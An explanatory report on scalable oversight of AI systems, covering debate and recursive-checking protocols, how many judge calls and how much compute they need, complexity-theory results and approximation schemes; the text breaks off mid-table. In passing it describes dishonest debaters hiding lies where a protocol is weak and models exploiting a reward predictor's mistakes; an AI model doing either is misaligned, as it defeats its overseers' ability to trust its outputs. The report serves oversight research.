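# Accuracy and compute in debate and recursive checking: how close AI oversight can get to full accuracy, and at what cost

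## What is being traded when oversight gets more compute?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Developers need it in training, to rate a model's outputs so that the model can learn from the ratings, and at deployment, to decide whether to act on an output. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Most proposals therefore use AI systems to help with the checking. That help takes computing power and human time, and the question is how much each improves accuracy.

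Suppose an AI system has written a 200-page social science report containing 400 claims. If a competent reader needs an hour to verify each claim, checking the whole report takes 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, and training might require thousands of such reports. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, which shows why a quick read-through is a poor substitute. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible choices, as well as unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then picking the most surprising one to analyse. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with shorter answers, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs one bit for each law to indicate whether the company broke it. An expert could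 check those bits by reading all the records, but that is a lot of work for a single training label.

### Debate and recursive checking

In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game. Each system states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to dispute, not a full comparison of destinations. Similarly, in a debate about a long document, the debaters reveal only the passages in dispute.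 The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues explicitly treat as empirical.

*Recursive checking* means splitting a claim into sub-claims, and splitting those again, until a judge can decide one directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) discusses debate alongside two such proposals: factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into manageable subtasks, and iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers automate a person's baseline judgement and then amplify it. Li and colleagues combine splitting with debate. Alice splits her claim into q sub-claims (the *width*) and answers each one. An agreed *aggregation rule*, such as "true if the majority are true", turns those answers into an answer on the claim. Bob picks one sub-claim, Alice splits it, and they repeat this for d levels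 (the *depth*), until a human decides the last sub-claim. Checking every branch instead would take q^d questions, or 10,000 at width 10 and depth 4.

A *judge call* is a question put to the human or trusted checker. Theorists usually model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no, so they also call these questions oracle queries. They want an *oversight protocol* to have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest debater can successfully defend a true claim. *Soundness* means that the protocol rejects a false claim with high probability, however cleverly a dishonest debater argues.

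### The budgets

"More compute" can mean at least four things: more rounds of argument, more judge calls, more computation by the debaters, or more time for the judge to read and think. A protocol can need little of one and far too much of another. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol that, as Li and colleagues point out, would reduce the 10,000 questions above to a single call to the human judge. The machines would still do the full computation, with a running time that grows as q^d.

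The number of judge calls is also an unreliable measure of the judge's time, because one call can involve a long passage. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) therefore measures the amount of human oversight by how many bits of the debate transcript the judge has to inspect.

Guan and colleagues track the checker's running time, the judge calls, the AI system's running time and the number of rounds separately, and their experiment shows how far these can diverge. They tested a protocol with a single AI system and no opponent, for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. The judge was a small image classifier, and the largest computation contained 2^26 questions to it, about 67 million. The checker made a median of about 76 judge calls, almost a million times fewer, with an error probability of 2^-40, roughly one in a trillion.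 The checker's own running time improved far less. Checking was faster than doing the whole computation only from about seven million questions upward, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. These running times exclude a one-time preprocessing step. The million-fold reduction in judge calls is the relevant figure if the judge is a person, but if the judge is a program that takes little compute, the eightfold reduction in running time is more relevant.

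### Quality against cost

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argued that the more central case for scalable oversight is one where people could eventually understand any single action an AI system takes, but don't have time to study them all. It considered this case more central than the one discussions often focus on, an AI system so capable that people cannot understand its actions at all. Oversight methods then serve to get better oversight from the same amount of human time. In the running example, a developer who allows 40 hours for the report has six minutes per claim. An error that takes an hour to find will get through, even though the reader could understand every part of it.

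Shlegeris grants that there is no practical difference between "too expensive to check" and "impossible to check" when an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if the project spent its entire budget on checking it, but very plausible that it would get past the checks that each action receives in practice. He offers no measurements to support this judgement about future systems.

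The budget per action depends on how many ratings training needs. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers could buy fewer ratings and spend more on each, a possibility he thinks people neglect. He also separates throughput, the number of ratings developers get for their money, from latency, the time each rating takes to arrive. When latency is too high, an agent sits idle waiting for approval or training runs on stale feedback. Extra rounds of debate must run one after another, so they add latency even when the number of judge calls stays the same.

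In the comments on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, one reader asked what it could mean to understand a single action. If an AI system solving a maze turns left, the turn makes sense only as part of the whole route. A reply gave the example of an AI system that submits a change to a code base. The reviewer has to rate the change and determine whether it adds a vulnerability, which requires knowing how good the submitted solution is, not what the best one would have been. Another reply said that for the maze, looking at where the system ends up is probably enough. This seems right for work whose parts each have their own purpose, but it is less reassuring when the merit of each part depends on all the others, as in some research reports.

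Another commenter, who co-wrote the doubly-efficient debate paper, agreed with the quantitative view and called that paper its purest case. The commenter added that the problem stops being purely quantitative with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with the compute available.

### Three meanings of accuracy

In one sense, accuracy is how often the protocol reaches the right verdict when it is run many times on the same claim. The verdict can vary between runs because the protocol itself involves random choices, such as which sub-claim Bob picks. The allowed chance of a wrong verdict in this sense is δ.

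Another meaning is the share of questions judged wrongly across a whole collection. Li and colleagues emphasize that their protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, while an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantees soundness on average over a distribution of questions. Training under the earlier protocol therefore leaves the debaters honest on all but a small fraction of the questions.

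Running a protocol several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose protocol A has an independent 1% chance of error on each of the report's 400 claims every time it runs, while protocol B is always wrong about the same four claims and right about the rest. Both make four mistakes per report on average. With a majority verdict over three runs, A's error rate drops to about 0.03%, or one mistake in every eight reports, but B still makes four mistakes in each report. An AI system that had worked out which kinds of claim B gets wrong could also put its falsehoods in claims of those kinds.

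Accuracy can also mean how close a reported probability is to the right one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) has debaters report probabilities and considers one objective that scores them by how close the judge's final belief comes to a target distribution. The suggested measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. This measure can disagree sharply with a count of right verdicts. If the right probability for a claim is 0.9 and the protocol returns 0.7, the divergence is about 0.12, but rounding to "probably true" still gives the right verdict. If the right probability is 0.51 and the protocol returns 0.49, the divergence is about 0.0008, but rounding gives the wrong verdict.

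### Approximation schemes

Computer scientists have a vocabulary for procedures that come as close to the right answer as one likes, for a price. Many optimisation problems have no known fast exact algorithm. The standard example is the shortest round trip through n cities. An approximation scheme takes the problem together with a tolerance ε > 0 and returns a solution within a factor of 1 + ε of the best one, so at ε = 0.1 the trip is at most 10% too long. Marx, in the lecture slides *Survey of connections between approximation algorithms and parameterized complexity*, sorts such schemes by running time:

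- A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS) runs in time polynomial in n for every fixed ε, but the exponent may grow as ε shrinks.
- An *efficient* one (EPTAS) keeps the exponent of n fixed. The dependence on ε sits in a separate factor, which may be exponential in 1/ε or worse.
- A *fully polynomial* one (FPTAS) runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

For a problem of size n = 100, one running time of each kind gives these numbers of steps:

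| Kind | Running time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTAS | n^(1/ε) | 10^20 | 10^200 |
| EPTAS | 2^(1/ε)·n | about 10^5 | about 10^32 |
| FPTAS | n³/ε | 10^7 | 10^8 |

At a billion steps per second, 10^20 steps take about 3,000 years and 10^8 take a tenth of a second. So a PTAS can exist for a problem and be useless even at a tolerance of 10%. At that tolerance the EPTAS in the table is about a hundred times faster than the FPTAS, but the schemes are ranked by how their running times grow as ε shrinks. The textbook chapter *Approximation Algorithms* describes the ideal as a running time that rises by no more than a constant factor when ε falls by a constant factor. The last row of the table meets this ideal, since ten times the precision takes ten times as many steps. Designers often reach such a running time by rounding the numbers in the input.

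The exponent in the first published scheme for a problem may be worse than necessary. Marx's slides *Efficient Approximation Schemes for Geometric Problems?* list several cases. Arora's 1996 algorithm for the round-trip problem in the plane took time n^O(1/ε), where O(·) hides constant factors. The 1998 journal version took 2^O(1/ε²)·n², which moved the problem from the first row of the table to the second.

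Randomised schemes resemble oversight more closely. They may sometimes miss the tolerance, but they usually are required to succeed with probability above 3/4, according to the encyclopedia article *Polynomial time approximation scheme*. Such a scheme has two error terms, ε for how close the answer should be and δ for how often it may fail to be that close.

### A scheme for oversight

This report uses "approximation scheme for oversight", which is not an established term, to mean a family of protocols for some class of claims, with one protocol for each error target δ > 0. With the protocol for δ, an honest debater can defend any true claim in the class, and the chance of a wrong verdict is at most δ whatever a dishonest debater does. The amount the protocol uses of whichever resource one cares about is a stated function of δ and the size of the task. The nearest precedent is *Alignment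 proposals and complexity classes*, which matches oversight proposals to the classes of problems they could solve in principle with a human judge who reliably handles polynomial-time problems and nothing harder. It does not include error rates, so it does not show what resources lowering them would take.

Li and colleagues give a small example that fits the definition. The report claims that a modelling assumption is justified, and the agreed rule is that the claim holds if most published papers in the field support it. Alice asserts that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it, so a paper drawn at random from her two-thirds is false support with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Bob draws one and the judge checks it. If they repeat this with k independent draws, they miss the lie with probability at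 most (3/4)^k. Nine judge calls bring δ below 10%, seventeen below 1%, and twenty-five below 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in error takes about eight more calls, however many papers the field contains. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, which is much slower than the 1/ε growth of the FPTAS in the table.

The multiplication is valid only if every check keeps its chance of catching a lie, whatever happened before. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states this condition for dialogues between a person and a single model. The model's answers can affect which question comes next, so the bound on each check must hold after every possible history of the dialogue.

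The analogy with approximation schemes is loose in some respects. A round trip that is 1% too long is almost as good as the shortest one, but a judge who returns "true" for a false claim is completely wrong. The tolerance ε therefore applies naturally only when the protocol outputs a number, such as a probability or an estimated effect. For yes-or-no verdicts, the parameter to adjust is δ. Repeating the protocol reduces δ with little compute, so most of the difficulty is in getting a single run that has a fair chance of exposing the lie. Unlike route-planning software, a protocol also has to meet its target against an opponent, a debater who may have studied it for weak spots.

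### What the accuracy converges to

Hoogland, of the alignment research organisation Timaeus, extended the wish for such schemes to AI safety in general in a 2025 post, *The Sweet Lesson*. The title plays on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation tend to win in AI research. Hoogland concludes that solutions to AI safety should also improve as compute grows. He gives debate as an example, saying that a longer and deeper debate should make developers more confident that they are rewarding honesty. In support, he cites a table in the paper by Irving and colleagues, which lists the classes of question that ideal debaters can settle as the number of rounds increases. The table doesn't show that the error on a given question falls, which needs a separate argument, like the one about sampled papers.

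One commenter asked, half in jest, whether this was already why people call it *scalable* alignment. The reply was that "scalable" in scalable oversight refers to extending human-level oversight to systems beyond human level. Debate and related methods often do improve with compute, but researchers have mostly hoped for this without saying so or requiring it, which is a reason to write the requirement down as a definition.

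Another comment raised reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that gets worse past a certain point. Developers train a model against a second model that predicts human ratings. As training goes on, the predicted rating keeps rising but the true quality eventually falls, because the trained model learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Compute spent on further training therefore widens the gap between predicted and true quality, while compute spent on a larger predictor narrows it. "Scales with compute" is ambiguous unless one specifies whether the compute goes to the supervised system or the supervisor.

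Hoogland adds the condition that the ideal limit of the procedure has to be safe. Irving describes debate and amplification as accelerated ways to evaluate a very large computation. For debate, the limit is that computation done in full, with exponential work to follow every branch of the argument. Full accuracy in this sense means reaching the verdict that the human judge's answers would produce if somebody worked through all the branches, and that verdict may not be true. Irving accordingly splits safety into two questions: whether the full computation remains safe under every perturbation, and whether training for debate yields one of those perturbed versions. Systematic bias in the human answers can make the full computation unsafe, whatever training yields. His example is automated safety research, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight and people like to be optimistic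 about new safety schemes.

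## How many judge calls does a debate need if every answer is reliable?

If the judge never makes a mistake, the full computation behind a debate gives the right verdict. If both debaters also play perfectly, one judge call can settle a dispute about a very large computation. The remaining work is what the judge has to read before making that call and what the debaters have to work out and write down.

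### Why one line of argument is enough

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, an arbitrary algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. If an AI system can first give H a string x to check, H can handle the larger class NP. For example, H may be unable to find a round trip through a list of cities that is shorter than 1,000 km, but it can check a trip the AI system supplies by confirming that it visits every city and adding up the distances.

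With a second debater, Alice supplies x, Bob replies with y, and Alice wins if H accepts. She can win against every possible reply exactly when the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) is true, where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". Each further turn adds a quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀. A fixed number of turns corresponds to a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This follows from a standard theorem that every PSPACE problem can be expressed as an alternating formula of this kind. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the debate result to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, who proved it in the 1970s and 1980s.

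The formula describes a game tree. With ten possible statements per turn and twenty turns, the tree has 10^20 endings. In principle, one can find the winner by working back from the endings. Alice wins from a position on her turn if at least one of her options wins, and from a position on Bob's turn only if all of his options lose for him. But two perfect players never choose a losing option when they have a winning one, so the ending they reach has the same winner as the full calculation. The judge only has to evaluate that one ending, much as an amateur can count the score after two masters have played a game of Go.

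Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20 (about a million), but suppose Alice claims 82,026. She must also say how many lie below 2^19, the halfway point. If she gives the true figure, 43,390, her count for the upper half is one too high, and Bob picks that half. If she puts the extra prime in the lower half, Bob picks the lower half instead. They repeat this within the chosen half, and after twenty halvings the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge tests. Until then, the judge only adds and subtracts. The same method settles disputes about a long simulation, with Alice stating the result at the midpoint and Bob choosing the half that contains an error.

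### Cross-examination

The PSPACE theorem allows the judge to read the whole transcript, which could be very long. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict every time. The judge can choose each bit based on the ones already read, and the debaters can write as much as they like.

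The main technique is cross-examination, which the paper traces to a 2020 write-up by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano and to the work on doubly-efficient debate. The disputed computation can be represented as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice argues that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob argues that it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, he claims, does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the output gate, he can simply point to that.
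3. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs, then checks whether the gate really turns those inputs into that value. Bob wins if it doesn't, or if he has pointed to the output gate and Alice's value for it is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

A circuit with three gates shows why Bob can always expose a lie. Let the output be (a AND b) OR (c AND d), with a, b and d equal to 1 and c equal to 0. The first AND gives 1, the second gives 0, and the output is 1. Suppose Alice wants to claim that the output is 0. If she reports both ANDs correctly, Bob names the OR gate, because 1 OR 0 is not 0. If she also changes the first AND to 0, the OR gate is consistent, but Bob names the AND gate, and the judge sees that both of its inputs are 1. She can move the error back towards the input but can't remove it, because the judge can read the input. If Alice reports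 every gate correctly, Bob has no error to name.

Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, and the check takes three more, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2^20 gates, that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds only one more. A human judge would use a short address to find one step, then answer a single question about whether that step follows.

### Paying in turns and transcript

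A different protocol has a much shorter transcript. It adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuits. It uses a circuit whose levels alternate between AND gates and OR gates, with an AND gate at the top. Alice claims that the top gate gives 0. An AND gate gives 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so she points to the input that she says is 0. That input comes from an OR gate, which gives 1 if either of its inputs is 1, so Bob points to the one that he says is 1. They take turns until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit per level to follow the path, plus the input bit at its end, for a total of the circuit's depth plus one.

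For a wide, shallow circuit the two protocols need almost the same reading. For a deep one they come apart:

| Circuit | Protocol | Bits the judge reads | Bits the debaters write | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2^20 gates, depth 20 | walking down | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| | cross-examination | 23 | about a million | 2 |
| 2^20 gates, depth 1,000 | walking down | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | cross-examination | 23 | about a million | 2 |

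The number of turns affects latency. In the walk, each debater has to wait for the other's move, whereas in cross-examination Alice can send all the gate values in one message and Bob can answer in another. The formal definition has the debaters alternate bit by bit, but Alice's values don't depend on anything Bob writes. Cross-examination therefore takes fewer turns, and on deep circuits the judge reads far less, but the transcript is as long as the computation.

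If the judge reads ℓ bits of the transcript, a debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds. A judge who chooses each bit after seeing the last has fewer than 2^ℓ positions they could possibly read. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that the debaters can skip every round in which the judge would never look. In place of a skipped reply from the opponent, the honest debater imagines an arbitrary one and continues from there. A judge who reads 23 bits therefore gains nothing from a debate longer than about eight million rounds.

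### Which problems need only logarithmic reading

Cross-examination also applies to the judge's own work. If a judge would have to read the entire transcript and run a long computation on it to decide the winner, Alice can write out that computation as well, and Bob can point to a wrong step. If the original judge's procedure is a circuit of m gates, the new judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. This works only once, because applying it again to the new, simpler judge mostly adds the three extra bits back.

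Combined with the PSPACE theorem, this result implies that O(log n) bits are enough for every PSPACE problem with an n-bit input. Each such problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, whose circuit has at most about n^c gates for some constant c, and the logarithm of n^c is c·log₂ n.

The converse also holds, with a small adjustment. If a judge reads only a·log₂ n bits for some constant a, it has at most n^a places to look, so both the debate and a lookup table of the judge's behaviour have polynomial size. The debaters and the judge could use that table as *advice*, a polynomial-length string that depends on the length of the input but not on its content. PSPACE with such advice is the class PSPACE/poly, and the 2026 theorem is that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the functions that a debate can decide when the judge reads O(log n) bits.

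If a function depends on all n bits of its input, the judge needs more than log₂ n queries. The judge must be able to reach every bit, and ℓ queries can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places, even when each query can depend on earlier answers. An input of 2^20 bits therefore requires at least 21 queries. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, comes close to this minimum. A circuit of 2^20 − 1 gates can compute it if each gate can output whether its two inputs differ, so cross-examination needs at most 23 queries.

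For an input of a million bits (n = 10⁶), a debate needs at least about 20 queries. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives this as the figure whatever the complexity of the problem, which seems too optimistic as a general claim. The upper bound is 43 queries if the judge's circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, though these are still tiny numbers. Nobody knows whether any efficiently solvable problem needs more than a few queries above the minimum, and finding out may be very hard. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 queries would imply that it has no circuit with fewer than 8n gates, while the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n.

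Letting the judge toss coins hardly changes the count. Even a judge who may err a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits if the function depends on every input bit. For each bit i, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite right answers. If one debater plays honestly for the first input and the other plays honestly for the second, the transcript is the same whichever input is real, so the judge can learn who is right only by reading bit i. A judge who reads too few bits will miss bit i for most values of i.

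### A constant number of bits

Three decades earlier, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) had proved a result that looks stronger. In its theorem, the judge tosses O(log n) coins to choose a constant number of bits of the debate to read, and can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. A true claim always wins if its defender plays well, and a false one is accepted with probability at most 1/2, which repeated checks can reduce.

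The protocol starts from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. A dishonest player could ignore the opponent's moves or misreport them, and a judge who samples a few moves would probably not notice. So in every round each player writes down a tree of its answers to all the challenges so far, and the judge compares the last two rounds. If they agree on a complete setting of the variables, that setting decides the winner. A dishonest player therefore has to stall to prevent complete agreement. To catch stalling, the judge picks one of that player's rounds at random and checks it, with the round before it, against the final ones. If the formula has n variables, the stalling player can make genuine progress, and so pass this check, in at most n − 1 rounds.

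With g rounds, the chance of missing the cheat is at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). For 100 variables and 401 rounds, this bound is just under a half. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many rounds, and getting it down to 1% takes 19,803. Keeping the 401 rounds and drawing more samples takes much less compute. The players finish writing before the judge tosses the coins, so each independent draw multiplies the bound by just under a half, and seven draws bring it below 1%.

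In that version of the protocol, the judge reads whole rounds, which can be long. Condon and colleagues have the players write their moves in an error-correcting code and add a final proof that the judge can spot-check, so that the judge only has to read individual bits. The encoding must make a debate about a false claim differ in a constant fraction of its places from any debate that would convince the judge. In plain cross-examination, it may differ in only one place. A judge who checked a random gate out of 2^20 would find a single false one about once in a million tries, so that protocol needs Bob to point to the false gate.

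The encoding makes the debate longer. Drucker estimates that the 1995 approach increases the size of a problem at least cubically, even with better components than were available at the time. If the original judge's circuit has size s, his own construction keeps the debate to s bits, up to logarithmic factors, and uses only slightly more than log₂ s coin tosses.

The constant number of bits here is consistent with the log₂ n minimum in *Debate is efficient with your time* because the two results count different things. Condon and colleagues count only the bits of the debate, and their judge can read the input without it being counted. Debate query complexity counts both, and its lower bound comes entirely from the input. The two systems also choose where the judge looks in different ways. In cross-examination, Bob's message gives the location and takes up 20 of the 23 bits, while in the 1995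 system coin tosses choose it, which takes O(log n) tosses and adds a small chance of error. The constant count is the better guide to a judge's effort when the input is a short question, but when the input is hundreds of pages of company records, it leaves out the work of reading them, which is the problem oversight is supposed to solve.

### Approximation can be as hard as an exact answer

The constant-query theorem also implies a limit on approximation. Suppose the first player in the formula game tries to satisfy as many clauses of the formula as possible. Condon and colleagues prove that, below some fixed tolerance, estimating how many clauses that player can satisfy is no easier than computing the number exactly, because a procedure that estimated it that closely could be used to solve any PSPACE problem.

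The proof turns the judge into a formula. O(log n) coin tosses have only polynomially many outcomes, and each outcome is given a few clauses that are all true exactly when the judge would accept after reading the bits that outcome selects. If the original claim is true, its defender can satisfy all the clauses. If it is false, at least half of the outcomes have an unsatisfied clause, so a constant fraction of all the clauses fail. A close enough estimate of how many clauses the defender can satisfy would therefore tell the two cases apart. This means the problem has no polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = PSPACE, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. In one variant of the game, a simple algorithm guarantees half the best possible number of clauses, but beyond some tolerance, getting closer is again as hard as solving the game. A developer therefore has no general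 way to skip the debate by having a fast program estimate how well the best arguments would do.

Hirahara and Ohsaka (2024), in *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems*, extended such hardness results to reconfiguration problems, where one solution must be transformed into another step by step without breaking the rules. They encode a PSPACE computation as a possibly exponentially long sequence of proofs, each differing from the next in at most one bit. A checker can test any proof in the sequence by reading a constant number of its bits. If the claim is false, at least one proof fails the test more than half the time, but something has to select that proof. They show that selecting it at random does not work in general, so the system still needs a role very like Bob's.

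### Few coins and a small error

Researchers have also asked how weak the judge can be. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2018), in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, recall that when both sides of a debate see everything, a judge with a fixed amount of memory and no coins can decide only the simple pattern-matching problems it could have solved alone. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, showed that a constant number of coin tosses lets such a judge decide every problem in P, with an error as small as one likes.

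The debaters take the judge step by step through a run of a machine that reads the input with 2k pointers, where k depends on the problem. At every step, the debater who argues for the claim reports the input symbol at each pointer. The judge has only one pointer, so they secretly pick one of the machine's pointers at random and follow it. If the debater lies about a pointer, the judge is following that pointer with probability greater than 1/(4k). If the run ends without a detected lie, the judge starts another with new random choices, and accepts the claim only if all m runs pass.

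In an earlier construction by the same three researchers, the simulated machine could run forever after a lie that the judge missed, so the later runs would never begin. Gezer's fix is to let the opponent concede a run, which an honest opponent does on seeing a lie. If the judge happened to be following the right pointer, the lie is exposed and the claim fails. If not, the run ends and the judge gets another chance.

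For an error of δ, the number of runs is ln δ / ln(1 − 1/(4k)), rounded up, or roughly 4k·ln(1/δ). With k = 2, each run uses four pointers and two coin tosses. An error of 10% then takes 18 runs and 36 tosses, 1% takes 35 runs and 70 tosses, and 0.1% takes 52 runs and 104 tosses. Each further tenfold cut in error takes about 17 more runs. The growth is logarithmic, as in the example of sampled papers, but each run here is a complete replay of up to about n^k steps, and the judge follows all of it. The small constants apply to coins and memory, and the judge saves no reading. Gezer also leaves open the case where neither player follows the intended strategy. A lie may then pass without a concession, and the judge may never finish.

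### What the ideal case assumes

All of this assumes the judge is right about the step they check. In cross-examination, one check decides the whole dispute, so a judge who gets it wrong reverses the verdict, however carefully the debaters narrowed the disagreement.

The debaters also need to know how the judge decides. To cross-examine the judge's work, Alice has to write it out gate by gate, which she can do for a program but not for a human reader or a language model whose workings nobody understands. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists such opaque judges as an open problem. The debaters also must not be free to invent the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that no useful debate is possible about a coin that nobody ever reveals, and that the halving method for simulations works only if the process is deterministic.

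The least realistic assumption is probably that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the dispute about primes, the judge's work grows slowly, reaching only 200 halvings and one primality test for numbers of up to 200 bits. But Alice has to know the exact count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. At n = 200 that is roughly 10^30 steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* the honest debater can win within a bounded running time, but it remains open whether a judge could still read only a logarithmic amount when the debaters' computing power is limited.

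## When do small errors in the parts stay small in the verdict?

Cross-examination reduces a dispute to a single step, but other verdicts combine many scores or estimates, each slightly off. How much these errors affect the verdict depends on the aggregation rule. Algorithm designers face the same problem when they round every number in the input to save time and then have to prove that the answer is still good.

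### Rounding in the knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, each of n items has a weight and a value, and the aim is to find the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. Suppose a developer has ten hours of expert time and four possible checks on an AI system, with an estimate of the losses each check would prevent:

| Check | Hours | Value | Value in units of $300, rounded down |
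|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $6,000 | 20 |
| B | 5 | $5,091 | 16 |
| C | 5 | $5,083 | 16 |
| D | 4 | $3,905 | 13 |

The standard exact method is dynamic programming. It keeps a table of the fewest hours needed to reach each possible total value, and updates the whole table for each new item. If Vmax is the largest value of any single item, the table has at most n·Vmax entries and needs n updates, so the method takes about n²·Vmax steps. This is slow when the values have many digits, because each extra digit makes the table ten times as long.

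In their lecture notes on approximation algorithms, *CS 598CSC*, Chekuri and Fox (2009) shorten the table by making the values coarser. An equivalent form of their method is to choose a tolerance ε, round every value down to a multiple of u = ε·Vmax/n, and solve the rounded problem exactly.

Let OPT be the true value of the best selection. Rounding lowers each item's value by less than u, and the best selection has at most n items, so its rounded value is at least OPT − n·u = OPT − ε·Vmax. The method returns the selection with the highest rounded value, so that selection's rounded value is also at least OPT − ε·Vmax, and its true value is at least as high. We can discard any item that exceeds the limit on its own, so each remaining item is a valid selection and OPT is at least Vmax. The loss is therefore at most ε·OPT.

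In units of u, the largest value is n/ε. Substituting this for Vmax gives a running time of about n³/ε, which matches Kuhn's calculation in *Algorithm Theory*. This is polynomial in both n and 1/ε, so the method is an FPTAS.

In the example, ε = 0.2 gives a unit of 0.2 × 6,000/4 = $300. The sum of all four values falls from 20,079 to 65 units, which makes the table about 300 times shorter. The best choice is B and C, worth $10,174, but rounding takes almost a full unit off each of them. The method picks A and D instead, with 33 units against 32. Their true value is $9,905, a loss of $269 or 2.6%, well within the proof's $1,200 limit. At ε = 0.02 the unit is $30, the table is ten times longer, and the method picks B and C, with 338 units against 330.

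Chekuri and Fox also describe a scheme that doesn't round. A greedy method, which takes items in order of value per unit of weight, loses at most about the value of one item. That loss is small enough if no item is worth more than ε·OPT. At most 1/ε items in the best selection can be worth more than that, so the scheme tries every set of up to 1/ε large items and fills the remaining space greedily. With 100 items and ε = 0.1, this takes about 10^22 steps, compared with 10^7 for rounding. The scheme is only a PTAS because the number of sets to try grows too fast as ε shrinks.

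Since the first knapsack FPTAS in 1975, the (1/ε)^4 term in the running time has fallen to (1/ε)^2, according to the running times listed by Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) in *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack*. Their own algorithm, which relies on other new results from the same year, reduces the exponent to 1.981. At ε = 0.001, ignoring smaller factors, the three terms are a trillion, a million and about 880,000.

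### From one level to many

The proof added up the losses on the items, so its bound on the total loss was n times the loss per item. A weighted average keeps the error smaller than a plain sum does. Suppose a judge scores the social science report 0.72 for its data, 0.87 for its methods and 0.41 for its presentation, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 0.703. Rounding each score to the nearest 0.05 changes the total to 0.685. Rounding moves each score by at most 0.025, and the weights add to 1, so the total also moves by at most 0.025, however many parts there are. A judge who can accept that error needs only 21 possible scores for each part, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

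If the rounding errors were random, they would partly cancel and the total would usually move much less. But a debater who knows the scale can prevent this by getting every part just past a midpoint, so designers should plan for the worst case. For example, if the correct score for each part is 0.676, each rounds to 0.70 and the total rises by 0.024.

The *Lipschitz constant* K of a rule describes this worst case. If every input is off by at most t, the output is off by at most K·t. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* imposes a related condition on debates with a noisy judge. A weighted average has K = 1, the difference between two scores has K = 2, and the sum of ten scores has K = 10. In recursive checking, the output of one level is an input to the next, so an error of t in the lowest sub-claims can grow to K·t, then K²·t, and after d levels K^d·t. To keep the final error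 within ε, each of the lowest sub-claims needs a tolerance of ε/K^d. For ε = 0.05, this gives:

| K | Tolerance at depth 4 | Tolerance at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|
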